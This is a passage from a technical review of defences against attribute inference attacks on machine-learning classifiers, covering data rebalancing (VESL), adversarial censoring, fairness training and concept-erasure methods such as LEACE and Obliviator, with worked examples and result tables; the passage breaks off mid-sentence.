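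In *Can we estimate privacy vulnerability of individual records?*, Kabir, Sultana and colleagues (2026) instead try to identify the people most exposed to attack and rebalance the training data around them. The classifiers take s as an input. The adversary knows the true y and uses the score-based and label-only attacks by Mehnaz and colleagues described earlier.

The researchers use a measure they call neighbourhood similarity to explain how exposed a person is. It is the share of the person's neighbours who have the same s. Neighbours are the training records that have the same y and are less than five away in their non-sensitive attributes. This distance goes up by one for each categorical attribute that differs, and by the difference in standard deviations for each numerical attribute. Since models tend to treat similar records alike, a model will treat someone whose neighbours are mostly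 married as married.

To test whether this is a cause, Kabir and colleagues picked 100 people from a census dataset, altered each one's neighbourhood to contain equal numbers of married and single people, and trained a new model each time. The two attacks then correctly identified the marital status of 51 and 49 of the 100 people, about as many as guessing would.

Their estimator, AttriVET, needs no model and flags a record as vulnerable if its neighbourhood similarity is higher than the share of the whole dataset with the same s. The researchers tested it on Adult and on samples of 50,000 records from each of the census and hospital datasets that Jayaraman and Evans had used. Its flags matched the success or failure of the attacks for 88% to 99% of records. The lowest figure was for the score-based attack on the census sample, where flagging every record would have been right 66% of the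 time.

The correlation between s and y alone may explain much of this success. Kabir and colleagues drew the census and hospital samples so that s and y each split evenly and had a correlation of magnitude 0.4. Anyone who knows y can then guess s correctly for 70% of people. AttriVET flagged 35,000 of the 50,000 hospital records, exactly 70%, and 35,023 of the census records. Since neighbours always share the same y, it may mostly flag people who have the more common value of s for their y.

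### How VESL rebalances the data

The defence, called VESL, uses AttriVET's flags to train an ensemble, a group of models that answer together:

1. For each value of s, separate the flagged records from the rest.
2. Divide the larger set into five parts, and match each part with an equal number of records drawn from the smaller set.
3. Combine the parts for the different values of s into five balanced training sets, train a model on each, and average the five models' parameters.
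4. Repeat with new random divisions to get five averaged models.
5. Answer each query by majority vote, or with one of the five models chosen at random.

Balancing weakens the link between s and y. For example, if most of the flagged married people have high incomes and most of the other married people have low ones, a model trained on equal numbers from each group no longer learns that married people earn more.

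The table shows the results for majority voting. The sensitive attribute is marital status in the census sample and Adult, and sex in the hospital sample:

| | Census | Adult | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation | 65.8% | 66.3% | 69.0% |
| Score-based attack, no defence | 66.4% | 70.0% | 68.6% |
| Score-based attack, VESL | 37.0% | 62.8% | 55.6% |
| Label-only attack, no defence | 69.8% | 70.6% | 70.4% |
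| Label-only attack, VESL | 35.1% | 65.8% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy on y, no defence | 79.4% | 84.5% | 80.5% |
| Accuracy on y, VESL | 76.4% | 79.1% | 76.1% |

VESL made every attack less successful than imputation and reduced the classifier's accuracy by three to just over five points. Choosing a model at random instead of voting reduced accuracy by about another point. For comparison, the researchers trained models with a penalty on the mutual information between s and the representation, applied only to the flagged records. The penalty reduced the attacks to chance, but accuracy on y fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, on the census and hospital samples. On Adult, accuracy was 75.7%, about what predicting a low income for everyone would give.

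The undefended models leaked little by this measure. Guessing s from y alone is right about 70% of the time on all three datasets, and no attack on an undefended model beat that by more than about half a percentage point. The imputation figures are lower because Kabir and colleagues assumed that the adversary's auxiliary data came from a somewhat different population.

### Attacking the defended model

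When s has two values, an attack that is right only 35% of the time is still informative, because the adversary can reverse every guess and be right 65% of the time. They can discover that reversing helps by testing the attack on a few people whose s they already know. On the census sample, VESL lowered the label-only attack's accuracy from 69.8% to 35.1%, but reversing the guesses raises it to 64.9%, so the effective reduction is about 5 points rather than 35.

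Kabir and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that 64.9% is below the 65.8% that imputation achieves without the model. But the model could still help an adversary who uses both methods, because the reversed attack might be right about people whom imputation gets wrong. The relevant test is whether imputation improves when the adversary also has the model's outputs, and the researchers didn't run it.

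The result also conflicts with their explanation of how VESL works. They argue that the defence makes the model about equally likely to favour the true value of s or the false one. In that case the attacks would be right about half the time, not 35% to 37%.

Kabir and colleagues also tested an adversary who picks targets. Their tool NeighVE creates neighbours for a person by changing some attributes at random, then estimates from the model's scores how exposed the person is. On Adult without a defence, the attacks were right for about 84% of the people in the quarter that NeighVE ranked as most exposed. With VESL, this fell to between 74% and 75%, but the attacks were right for only 63% to 66% of people overall. Targeting therefore still added 9 to 12 points, compared with about 13 without the defence. NeighVE still seems to find people who are easier to attack, although Kabir and colleagues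 conclude that it no longer does. Some of these people's sensitive attributes may also be easy to guess by imputation, which the researchers didn't measure for this group.

They also tried an older attack on the census sample, but it barely beat imputation even without a defence. None of the adversaries was designed to attack VESL. An adversary designed to attack it could train an attack model on the defended classifier's outputs for people with known s, as Aalmoes and colleagues did with ordinary classifiers. Against the version that picks a model at random, the adversary could also repeat each query until it had outputs from all five models.

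Deleting s would stop both of the main attacks, because a model that never receives s gives the same answer whichever value the adversary tries. Kabir and colleagues report that models trained without s also predicted y more accurately than VESL on all three datasets, with 78.5% accuracy on the census sample, 82.0% on Adult and 76.6% on the hospital sample. They respond that removing s is not always feasible, and that VESL lets a model keep learning from it.

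VESL does more for people whose labels are visible to others. The figures below follow from the demographic parity gaps that the researchers report:

| Best attack on the label alone | Census | Adult | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74% | 67% | 78% |
| VESL with majority voting | 60% | 60% | 62% |

On the census and hospital samples, the labels predicted without a defense revealed more about s than the true outcomes would have, and VESL removed more than half of the advantage they gave over guessing s. Kabir and colleagues don't report this advantage for the models trained without s, so it is unclear whether deleting the column would have protected these people as well as VESL did.

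## Retraining the classifier with a penalty on leakage

Developers can also keep the training data as it is and change what training optimizes. Ordinary training adjusts a classifier to make fewer errors on y. To protect s, developers add an estimate of leakage and minimize:

(prediction error on y) + λ × (estimated leakage of s)

A larger weight λ gives secrecy more importance relative to accuracy. The developers need to know the sensitive attribute s for the people in the training data, but the finished classifier does not need it as an input. The developers can estimate leakage with a simulated adversary, with a bound from information theory, or from the difference in predictions between groups.

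### Adversarial censoring

In adversarial censoring, a second network learns to predict s from the representation z while the classifier learns to defeat it. Let E be the encoder, the layers that compute z from x. Let C be the layers that predict y from z, and D the second network. Song and Shmatikov write the objective as:

min over E and C, max over D, of the average of [γ log p_D(s | z) − log p_C(y | z)]

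Here p_D(s | z) is the probability that D gives to a person's true s, p_C(y | z) is the probability that C gives to the true y, and γ is the weight on secrecy. One training step works like this:

1. Run a batch of records through the encoder to get their representations.
2. Hold the encoder fixed and adjust D so that it predicts s better.
3. Hold D fixed and adjust the encoder and C so that C predicts y better and D predicts s worse.

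In *Quantifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks of Contrastive Learning*, He and Zhang (2021) carry out step 3 with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and D. Normally, the gradient passed back through z would change the encoder to help D. The layer multiplies this gradient by −λ, so the encoder changes in the direction that makes D's task harder.

Step 3 can raise D's loss without removing s. With two groups of equal size, D's average loss is 0.69 if it gives each person a 50% chance of being in either group. If the encoder changes so that D gives the correct group only a 1% chance, the loss rises to 4.6. The objective favours this higher loss, even though anyone could then identify every person's group by reversing D's predictions. *CutClean* (2026) points out that an encoder can produce such wrong predictions only if z still encodes s reliably.

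This could not happen if developers retrained D fully after every change to the encoder, as Hamm did with simple classifiers. The best possible D would reverse its predictions, and its loss would never exceed 0.69. But full retraining is slow for large networks, so developers usually update D a little at a time.

Another remedy is to change the encoder's objective. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) trains the encoder to make the adversary as uncertain as possible, so a 50% guess is ideal. *CutClean* instead penalizes an estimate of the mutual information between D's guesses and s. Guesses that are always wrong carry as much information about s as guesses that are always right, so making D always wrong does not reduce the penalty.

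### Penalizing information without an adversary

Adversarial censoring is closely related to a penalty on the mutual information I(z; s). For the best possible D, the average of log p_D(s | z) equals I(z; s) minus the entropy of s, which is constant. A weaker D underestimates I(z; s), so training can stop while z still reveals s.

A different method replaces D with an estimate that errs in the other direction. Its objective is:

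maximize I(z; y) − β I(z; x) − λ I(z; s)

The three terms keep information about the target, discard information about the input in general, and discard information about s in particular. Developers can't compute these quantities exactly for a large network, so they use bounds. To bound I(z; s), they add a decoder, a network that reconstructs x from z and s together:

I(z; s) ≤ I(z; x) + (reconstruction error) − constant

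The decoder receives s separately, so z can omit s without making the reconstruction worse. If z holds little information but still allows a good reconstruction, little of that information can be about s.

In a training step, the encoder gives a mean and a spread for each entry of z and draws the entry at random from that range. C then predicts y from z, and the decoder reconstructs x. The step adjusts all three networks together to reduce:

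(prediction error on y) + (β + λ) × KL + λ × (reconstruction error)

KL measures how far the distribution of z for one input is from its distribution across all inputs, and the average KL estimates I(z; x). Song and Shmatikov print the reconstruction term with the opposite sign, which would favour bad reconstructions.

Because the bound overestimates leakage, this method can penalize information unrelated to s. For example, a decoder that reconstructs photographs badly makes the estimated leakage high whatever z contains. The information penalty that Kabir and colleagues tested hid s, but it also left the classifier no better than guessing on two of three datasets.

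### Constraining the predictions

A fairness constraint leaves z alone and acts on ŷ. With demographic parity as the constraint, the developers solve:

minimize the prediction error on y, subject to d ≤ ε

where d is the demographic parity gap. An ε of 0.02 would limit the best attack on a hard label to 51% balanced accuracy.

One way to solve this is exponentiated gradient descent, which Alekh Agarwal and colleagues applied to fairness in 2018. It sets a price λ on the gap and adjusts the price over many rounds. If group B gets more positive labels than group A, a round goes roughly as follows:

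1. Measure the gap in the current predictions.
2. Multiply the price by a factor that is larger when the gap is further above ε.
3. Train a new classifier as if each positive label cost λ/π_B more for people in group B and λ/π_A less for people in group A, where π_A and π_B are the groups' shares of the population.
4. Add this classifier to a collection.

With a penalty of 0.1 and the lender's two equal groups, it is worth labeling someone "repay" if their chance of repaying is above 40% in group A or 60% in group B. A classifier that does not receive s can only approximate this rule from the other features. After training, the algorithm answers each query with a classifier drawn at random from the collection.

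### Overlearning

Song and Shmatikov tested adversarial censoring and the information penalty and concluded that neither could reliably hide s in a representation. They call it "overlearning" when a network trained on a simple task also learns to recognize attributes the task does not require.

In the experiment with the gender classifier mentioned earlier, which used UTKFace photographs, the attack identified race from ordinary representations 62.18% of the time, compared with 42.52% for guessing. Adversarial censoring reduced the attack's accuracy to 53.28%, while accuracy on gender fell only from 90.4% to 90.2%.

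The researchers then designed a stronger attack, called de-censoring. The adversary needs auxiliary data with known s, and must be able to run those records through the encoder. The attack has four steps:

1. Train a separate network to predict s directly from x. Its internal representations make s easy to read.
2. For each auxiliary record, compute the censored representation z and the separate network's representation.
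3. Train a small network to convert the censored version into the uncensored one.
4. Train an attack model to predict s from the converted representations, and apply it to the target's z.

De-censoring raised the attack's accuracy on race to 59.38%, which restored about two-thirds of the accuracy lost to censoring. The conversion can't add information about s that z lacks, so censoring had left that information in z, in a form that the simpler attack didn't use.

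The table compares the two methods on several datasets. For censored models, it gives the attack's accuracy after de-censoring:

| Target and sensitive attribute | Guessing s | Attack: no censoring | Attack: adversarial censoring | Attack: information penalty | Accuracy on y: none / adversarial / penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace: gender; race | 43% | 62% | 59% | 54% | 90% / 90% / 88% |
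| FaceScrub: gender; which of 500 people | 1% | 34% | 40% | 16% | 99% / 98% / 98% |
| Places365: indoors or outdoors; which of 365 kinds of scene | 1% | 31% | 20% | 3% | 91% / 91% / 90% |
| Health records: risk of death; age band | 16% | 33% | 33% | 27% | 84% / 80% / 83% |
| Twitter: author's age; author's identity | 7% | 38% | 37% | not tested | 76% / 58% / not tested |

Adversarial censoring did badly throughout. On Twitter it lowered accuracy on y by 18 points and gave almost no protection. But on Places365 the information penalty nearly hid the kind of scene while lowering accuracy by less than two points, so these results don't support the broad conclusion that censoring can't suppress s.

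On FaceScrub, de-censoring identified people more often from censored representations than the simpler attack did from uncensored ones. Some of its gain may therefore come from being a better attack in general, rather than from undoing the censoring. Song and Shmatikov don't report how well de-censoring works on uncensored models.

On FaceScrub and Twitter, strengthening the censoring by raising γ reduced accuracy on y but left the attack about as successful. On UTKFace and Yelp reviews, it made the attack more successful. The researchers suggest that the simulated adversary came to dominate training, which made the censoring counterproductive. The wrong but informative guesses that *CutClean* describes could also produce this pattern.

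Other researchers have seen the same gap between the simulated adversary and a later one. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), the adversary's predictions became less accurate during training, but a new classifier trained afterwards could still recover the sensitive attribute. Elazar and Goldberg reported the same result for text in 2018. A developer who measures leakage only with D will therefore underestimate it.

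### Attributes that never varied in training

Censoring a sensitive attribute requires training data in which that attribute varies. Song and Shmatikov trained four more gender classifiers, each on faces of only one race, then attacked their representations of faces of four races. The attacks identified race correctly between 60.8% and 62.0% of the time, almost as often as with the classifier trained on everyone. A simulated adversary could not have learned to distinguish races from any of these training sets, because everyone in each set was the same race.

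The features that distinguish faces by gender apparently also distinguish them by race. The researchers compared a gender classifier with a network trained to predict race and found that the early layers of both had learned very similar features.

A developer usually censors the last layer before the prediction, but an adversary who holds the whole model can take an earlier layer and train it further on a small set of records with known s. On FaceScrub, with strong censoring of the last layer, this attack identified people 1.6 to 5.6 points more accurately than a network trained from scratch on the same records, whichever layer the adversary started from. Censoring the first layer at the same strength blocked the attack but reduced accuracy on gender by 45 points. Weaker censoring of that layer blocked most of these attacks and reduced accuracy on gender by 1.7 points.

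Overlearning does not appear in every experiment. He and Zhang also trained a gender classifier on UTKFace, using a larger network and sharper images. Their attack identified race correctly 42.2% of the time, against 42.1% for guessing. Attack models with more layers did no better. However, they trained the attack on representations of the classifier's own training images. A network can represent these differently from new images, which might have weakened the attack. They did find leaks in ordinary classifiers trained to distinguish indoor from outdoor scenes.

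The results were very different for contrastive learning, a way of training an encoder without labels. It makes the representations of two altered copies of the same image similar and those of different images dissimilar. The encoder therefore learns whatever distinguishes one image from another, and developers can add a prediction layer for almost any task. On the same faces, the attack identified race from such an encoder 70.1% of the time. Adversarial censoring reduced this to 60.2% and preserved accuracy on gender, but most of the leak remained. Removing one attribute from an encoder becomes harder as the number of uses it is meant to serve grows.

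### Fairness training as a defence for outputs

All of these attacks use representations. Many services release only a label or a score, which gives an adversary much less information than a representation made up of hundreds of numbers. Aalmoes and colleagues argue that fairness training is an effective defence in this setting.

They test it with the same attacks they used on ordinary classifiers, which they call AdaptAIA. The version for scores chooses the threshold that minimizes:

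(1 − TPR)² + FPR²

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of group 1 that the attack correctly assigns to group 1, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of group 0 that it wrongly assigns to group 1. A perfect attack would make the sum of the two error rates, (1 − TPR) + FPR, zero.

The researchers applied two fairness algorithms to census, COMPAS, medical (MEPS) and face (LFW) data, and removed race and sex from the inputs. Exponentiated gradient descent enforced demographic parity on labels. Adversarial debiasing trained the classifier against a second network that predicted s from the score. Without these defences, AdaptAIA achieved balanced accuracies of 53% to 78% on labels and 57% to 79% on scores. With them, its balanced accuracy fell to about 50% for both race and sex on all four datasets.

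Adversarial debiasing uses the same idea as adversarial censoring, but D takes the score ŷ as input instead of the representation z. This probably explains much of the difference in results. There are few ways for a single score to contain information that D misses and another attack could find, but many for a long representation. The attack was also trained on the defended classifier's outputs, so it could adapt to the defence.

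Both defences still worked when the adversary's data came from a different population. Aalmoes and colleagues tested this by training a classifier on census records from Alabama and giving the adversary records from each of the other states in turn.

Protecting labels reduced the classifier's accuracy by 15% on the census data and 5% on MEPS. The census loss looks far larger than necessary, and seems due more to how this algorithm performed than to hiding s. Ordinary classifiers on similar census data are right about 85% of the time, and predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 75% of the time while revealing nothing. Zhao and Gordon closed most of the gap between men and women on the Adult census data while losing less than one point of accuracy.

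The choice of fairness standard matters too. Equalized odds can leave a gap in the labels, as it does for the lender's perfect classifier. The size of that gap is:

d = g × |TPR_y − FPR_y|

where g is the true gap in outcomes, TPR_y is the rate of positive labels among people with y = 1, and FPR_y is the rate among people with y = 0. If the lender's classifier labels 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters "repay" in each group, d is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and an attack on the label is right 66% of the time. Aalmoes and colleagues prove that equalized odds prevents the attack only if the true outcome is unrelated to s or the label is unrelated to the true outcome.

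Exponentiated gradient descent draws a classifier at random for each query, which creates another weakness that their attack does not exploit. If the service makes a fresh draw each time, an adversary could submit the same record repeatedly and estimate how often it gets each label. This frequency acts as a score, which can reveal s even when single labels don't. The service could prevent this by always returning the same label for the same record.

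### What remains in the representation, and in the old model

In *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked the outputs and the representations of the same classifiers. They trained models to detect smiles in CelebA photographs, with one sex outnumbering the other nine to one in the training data. They then retrained the models with a fairness method that blends examples from the two groups. The test images were split evenly between men and women.

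| What the adversary sees | Accuracy on sex |
|---|---|
| Score from the original model | 56.5% |
| Score from the fair model | 47.5% |
| Representation from the original model | 83.4% |
| Representation from the fair model | 82.9% |
| Scores from both models | 75.2% |
| Representations from both models | 87.6% |

Fairness training removed nearly all the leakage from the score. Guesses of the sensitive attribute based on the score were right 47.5% of the time, and reversing them would raise that only to 52.5%. The training barely reduced leakage from the representation z, so it would hide a person's attribute from a user who sees only scores but not from an engineer who can read z.

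The old and new scores together can reveal an applicant's group, even when neither score reveals much alone. Suppose a lender's fairness training raises scores in group A and lowers them in group B until the two groups' scores look alike. An applicant whose score rose from 0.4 to 0.5 is then probably in group A, and one whose score fell from 0.6 to 0.5 is probably in group B, even though both now have the same score.

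Tian and colleagues suggest that an adversary could record a service's outputs over time, or report a model as biased so that its owner has to correct it. The adversary needs a person's scores from both the old and new models. Someone who applies for a loan after the change is therefore safe from this attack unless the adversary still has access to the old model. Withdrawing the old model helps, but people keep the scores they have already received. Companies may also have to keep old versions for audits.

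Adding noise during training, with a form of differential privacy, reduced the attack on both scores to 57.3% but also made the smile detector less accurate.

### Fair fine-tuning and the training population

Fairness training can also help hide facts about a whole dataset. Naidu (2026), in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, studies an adversary who wants to know the make-up of the training population, such as whether a bank trained its model on men or on women. Knowing this would not reveal a particular applicant's sex.

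The method takes a finished classifier, trains it further on people from the other group, and minimizes:

(prediction error on y) + λ × Δ_EO

Δ_EO is the equalized odds gap. It compares how often people in each group get a positive label, separately for those with y = 1 and those with y = 0, and takes the larger difference. Each training step computes the errors and this gap on a batch, then adjusts the classifier to reduce their weighted sum. The batch includes some of the original training data because without it the classifier forgets what it learned about the first group.

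Naidu gives a bound for the adversary's advantage:

advantage ≤ Δ_EO × W

W measures how much the mix of groups differs between the two possible training populations, after accounting for the outcome y. It is 1 if one population is all men and the other all women. A classifier with no equalized odds gap gives positive labels at the same rate to men and women with the same outcome, so changing the proportion of men among people with that outcome does not change the rate.

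This argument compares one classifier's behaviour on two populations. The adversary instead tries to tell apart classifiers trained on different populations. The bound therefore covers only one clue the adversary might use, not everything the model could reveal about its training data.

In the experiments, the difference in the classifier's accuracy between two groups could reveal the sensitive attribute. When a model was trained to predict income from the records of Californian men, its accuracy differed by 14.3 points between men and women. Fair fine-tuning reduced this difference to 2.5 points and the equalized odds gap from 78.0% to 4.3%, while accuracy for men fell from 79.6% to 75.7%. When the groups were white and non-white people, the difference fell from 15.3 to 3.7 points, but accuracy for white people fell by almost nine points.

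Most of the reduction in the accuracy difference between men and women came from further training on women's records. Without the fairness penalty (λ = 0), this training reduced the difference to 4.2 points, and the penalty removed only another 1.7. The penalty did much more to reduce the equalized odds gap, which was still 20.6% without it.

Too large a penalty widened the accuracy difference. With λ at 5, it rose to 10.8 points, even though the equalized odds gap fell to 1.3%. A classifier can have equal error rates for men and women with the same income and still be more accurate for one sex overall. If it recognizes low earners better than high earners, it will be more accurate for whichever sex has more low earners. On COMPAS, fine-tuning with the standard λ of 1 raised the accuracy difference from 2.0 points to 3.4.

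Naidu counts an accuracy difference below 10 points as undetectable. But one of the attacks in the paper uses only which group has the higher accuracy, so a small, consistent difference is enough if the adversary has plenty of test records. The experiments also concentrate on the extreme case of a model originally trained on no women, which was the only case where the difference was large. When men made up between 50% and 90% of the original training data, the difference was at most 1.6 points even without fine-tuning.

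## Erasing the attribute inside a finished classifier

The fairness training that Tian and colleagues tested hid sex from a classifier's scores but left it readable in the representation z. A developer can instead keep the classifier's weights and edit z directly, which researchers call concept erasure. The developer runs records with known s through the finished network, uses the resulting values of z to fit a transformation, and inserts that transformation before the prediction layer. This takes much less computation than retraining a large network, and many methods work without knowing the target attribute y.

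The simplest methods hide s only from linear predictors, which use a weighted sum of the entries of z.

### Linear erasure in two dimensions

Suppose the lender's network describes each applicant with two numbers, z₁ and z₂. Half of group A is at the point (−2, −1) and half at (0, 1). Half of group B is at (0, −1) and half at (2, 1). Subtracting z₂ from z₁ gives −1 for everyone in A and 1 for everyone in B, so a linear predictor can identify every applicant's group.

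Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which dates from 2020, removes such signals one at a time:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict s from z.
2. Flatten z along the direction that this classifier uses, so that its output becomes the same for everyone.
3. Train a new classifier on the flattened representations, and repeat until it does no better than guessing.

In the example, the first classifier uses z₁ − z₂. Setting that difference to zero moves every applicant onto the line z₁ = z₂. But group A's average is now (−0.5, −0.5) and group B's is (0.5, 0.5), so a new classifier can still predict the group better than chance. The second round removes variation along that line too, which leaves every applicant at (0, 0). The representation then contains no information about group or repayment. Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, so losing a few does less damage.

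RLACE, from 2022, sets a projection against an adversary, much as Hamm's minimax filter does. The adversary trains a linear model to predict s, and the projection P changes to make the adversary's lowest achievable loss as high as possible:

max over P, min over w, of the average loss in predicting s from Pz

The adversary's weights are w, and P is an orthogonal projection, which flattens some directions and preserves distances in the rest. If P can flatten only one direction in the example, the best choice is to drop z₁ and keep z₂, because z₂ is −1 for half of each group and 1 for the other half.

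In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) replaced this contest with an exact formula. They proved that linear predictors using z do no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average z. The result covers convex losses, for which the average loss over several predictions is never lower than the loss at their average. A linear predictor's average loss within a group is therefore at least its loss on the group's average z. If all groups share one average, the predictor can't beat a constant guess. If the averages differ, adding a small weight in the direction of the difference improves on the best constant guess, at least for the loss classifiers normally use.

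LEACE makes the averages equal while changing z as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance:

z′ = z − W⁺PW(z − μ)

The formula works from right to left. It subtracts the overall average μ, and W then rescales z so that it varies equally in every direction. P keeps only the directions that are correlated with s, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result from z removes those directions. With two groups, the formula simplifies to:

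z′ = z − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference between the group averages and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of z vary together. In the example, μ is (0, 0), δ is (2, 0) and the fraction works out at (z₁ − z₂)/2. LEACE therefore moves each applicant to (z₂, z₂).

| Method | Group A | Group B | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | (−2, −1), (0, 1) | (0, −1), (2, 1) | 0 |
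| INLP, one round | (−1.5, −1.5), (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5), (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 3 |
| RLACE | (0, −1), (0, 1) | (0, −1), (0, 1) | 2 |
| LEACE | (−1, −1), (1, 1) | (−1, −1), (1, 1) | 1 |

RLACE sets z₁ to zero, while LEACE replaces it with the value predicted from z₂. LEACE's smaller change matters if the developer wants to keep the existing prediction layer, because that layer was trained on unedited representations.

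### Guardedness and later classifiers

LEACE makes the two groups identical in this example, but it usually equalizes only their averages, and a later step might exploit the differences that remain. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) studied when such exploitation happens in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*.

They define guardedness relative to a family of predictors V, such as all linear models that output probabilities. Let H_V(s) be the lowest average loss that any member of V can achieve without using z, and H_V(s | z) the lowest it can achieve with z. The difference is called V-information:

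I_V(z → s) = H_V(s) − H_V(s | z)

A representation z is ε-guarded if its V-information about the sensitive attribute s, which measures how much z helps a set of predictors V predict s, is less than ε. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information, and no further calculation on z can increase it. If V contains only linear models, a later nonlinear step can make s easier for those models to predict. Classifiers include such a step even when their logits are linear, because picking the class with the highest logit is a nonlinear operation.

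The researchers' first theorem gives a case in which the protection carries over to a classifier's labels. It applies when the sensitive attribute s and the label each have two values and the family V consists of "discretized" linear models, which give one of only two probabilities, depending on which side of a straight boundary z falls. If z is ε-guarded against these models, so is the label of any two-class linear classifier. The label also depends only on which side of a straight boundary z falls, so any rule for guessing s from the label is itself a discretized linear model of z, and z is already guarded against those.

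A similar result holds for accuracy. Suppose the two groups are the same size and no linear classifier can predict s from z with more than 50% + ε accuracy. The demographic parity gap d of any two-class linear classifier on z is then at most 2ε.

Equal averages alone do not satisfy the assumptions of either result. Ravfogel and colleagues illustrate linear guardedness with four clusters of people, one in each quadrant of a plane. For example, half of group A could be at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1), with group B split evenly between (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing. If a linear model raises the predicted probability of belonging to A for people at (1, 1), it lowers that probability equally for people at (−1, −1), so it can't improve on giving everyone a 50% chance.

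But a lender's classifier might predict "repay" only when z₁ + z₂ is above 1. Half of group A would get that label and nobody in group B would, so someone who saw the label could guess the group correctly 75% of the time. The first theorem doesn't apply because a discretized model could use the same boundary to predict s.

With four classes, the predicted class can fully reveal a person's group. If the classes have weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), the logits at the point (1, 1) are 2, 0, −2 and 0, so the classifier predicts the first class. Each of the other points also gets its own class.

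The second theorem generalizes this example. Suppose straight boundaries divide the space of representations into K regions, and everyone in a region has the same s. Even if z is guarded against linear models, there is a K-class linear classifier whose labels reveal s almost perfectly. The theorem establishes only that such a classifier exists, so a developer who trains a classifier to predict something else may never produce one.

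Ravfogel and colleagues tested both results on Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. They used BERT, a language model, to turn each biography into a representation, and RLACE to remove gender from it. They then trained classifiers to tell two professions apart, for 15 random pairs of professions. The predicted professions revealed little about gender. Two-class classifiers trained deliberately to reveal gender revealed somewhat more. The researchers took this as a sign that RLACE's protection did not carry over perfectly to new biographies.

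The researchers also trained classifiers with up to 64 classes to reveal gender. Four to eight classes were enough for the labels to reveal it almost completely. The classes were arbitrary codes rather than professions, and the researchers trained each classifier jointly with a second model that guessed gender from the code. An operator who wanted to extract gender from linearly erased representations could do the same. The experiment does not show that a classifier trained to recognize many professions would leak gender this way.

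### Matching whole distributions

A small neural network could separate the four clusters without help from a later classifier. To stop every possible adversary, an edit must give the representations the same distribution in each group, not just the same average. Three recent methods attempt this. Their developers tested them on Bias in Bios and on DIAL, a collection of tweets with race labels based on dialect. The target attribute in DIAL is either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentions another user.

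Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, train an orthogonal projection to make the groups' distributions match. They define the similarity of two representations a and b as exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²), which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. The parameter σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. They then minimize the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

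MMD² = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

If the groups have the same distribution, people are as similar on average to members of the other group as to their own, and the MMD is zero. With this definition of similarity, the MMD is zero only in that case. The developer chooses how many directions the projection keeps. Keeping fewer hides s better but loses more of the other information.

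Large differences between group averages were hard to remove by training, so Saillenfest and Lemberger got better results by applying a version of LEACE first. If the MMD were exactly zero across the population, no adversary could recover the attribute, but training only makes the MMD small on a sample.

On the Bias in Bios dataset, attacks identified gender from BERT's 768-number representations 99.4% of the time. Always guessing the larger group would be correct 53.5% of the time. Keeping 150 directions reduced the attacks' accuracy to 55.9%, but also lowered accuracy on profession from 80.0% to 65.5%. Keeping 50 directions reduced both accuracies to 54.1%.

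The method also worked well on GloVe word representations. The accuracy of attacks that distinguished male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 51.8%. The correlation between the model's word similarities and human ratings fell only from 0.70 to 0.64.

It was less successful on DIAL. Keeping 15 directions reduced the accuracy of attacks on race from 88.0% to 57.2% and accuracy on sentiment from 75.8% to 70.2%. Two earlier methods that transform z with a neural network did better, with 53.7% accuracy for attacks on race and 73.9% on sentiment. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to linear projection, which has to discard many directions to remove an attribute that the network encodes nonlinearly.

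### Obliviator

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use a neural network to transform z. They measure leakage with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is high when people with similar representations also tend to have similar values of s. For n people, they estimate it as:

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²

K lists the similarity between every pair of representations, L does the same for s, and H subtracts the averages. With a suitable measure of similarity, the HSIC for the whole population is zero only if the representation and s are independent. Obliviator reduces it over several rounds, each with two steps:

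1. Train a small network to transform the representation so that its HSIC with s falls, while its HSIC with the original representation stays high. If y is known, its HSIC with y must stay high too.
2. Consider smooth functions of the result that have no covariance with s. Keep those most strongly correlated with the original representation and with y, and use them as the input for the next round.

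Akbari and colleagues report that Obliviator reduced the accuracy of attacks to chance on all three tasks, while attacks on the best earlier methods stayed 8 to 14 points above chance. The last few points took the longest to remove. On Bias in Bios, without using profession labels, Obliviator took 22 seconds to reduce the accuracy of attacks on gender from 99.4% to 70%, and 324 seconds to reduce it from 60% to chance.

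The loss of accuracy depended heavily on how closely s and y were related, as the theory of the trade-off predicts. When each sentiment class in DIAL contained equal numbers of tweets in each dialect, reducing the accuracy of attacks on race to 55% lowered accuracy on sentiment from 75.4% to 74.5%. In a sample where 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones were in African-American English, reducing the accuracy of attacks to 55% lowered accuracy on sentiment from 72.4% to 57.8%.

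Obliviator does not guarantee that training will reach independence. Akbari and colleagues also found that an attack can fail even when the attribute is still recoverable. After they tried to erase gender in one step with a deeper network, neural-network attacks did no better than chance, but a support vector machine still predicted gender correctly about 80% of the time. When they compressed the representation, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine, so the erasure had not removed the gender information.

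### The autoencoder method

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, published a simpler method in October 2026. An encoder converts z to a new representation z′ with 512 numbers, and a decoder reconstructs z from z′ and s. Training minimizes:

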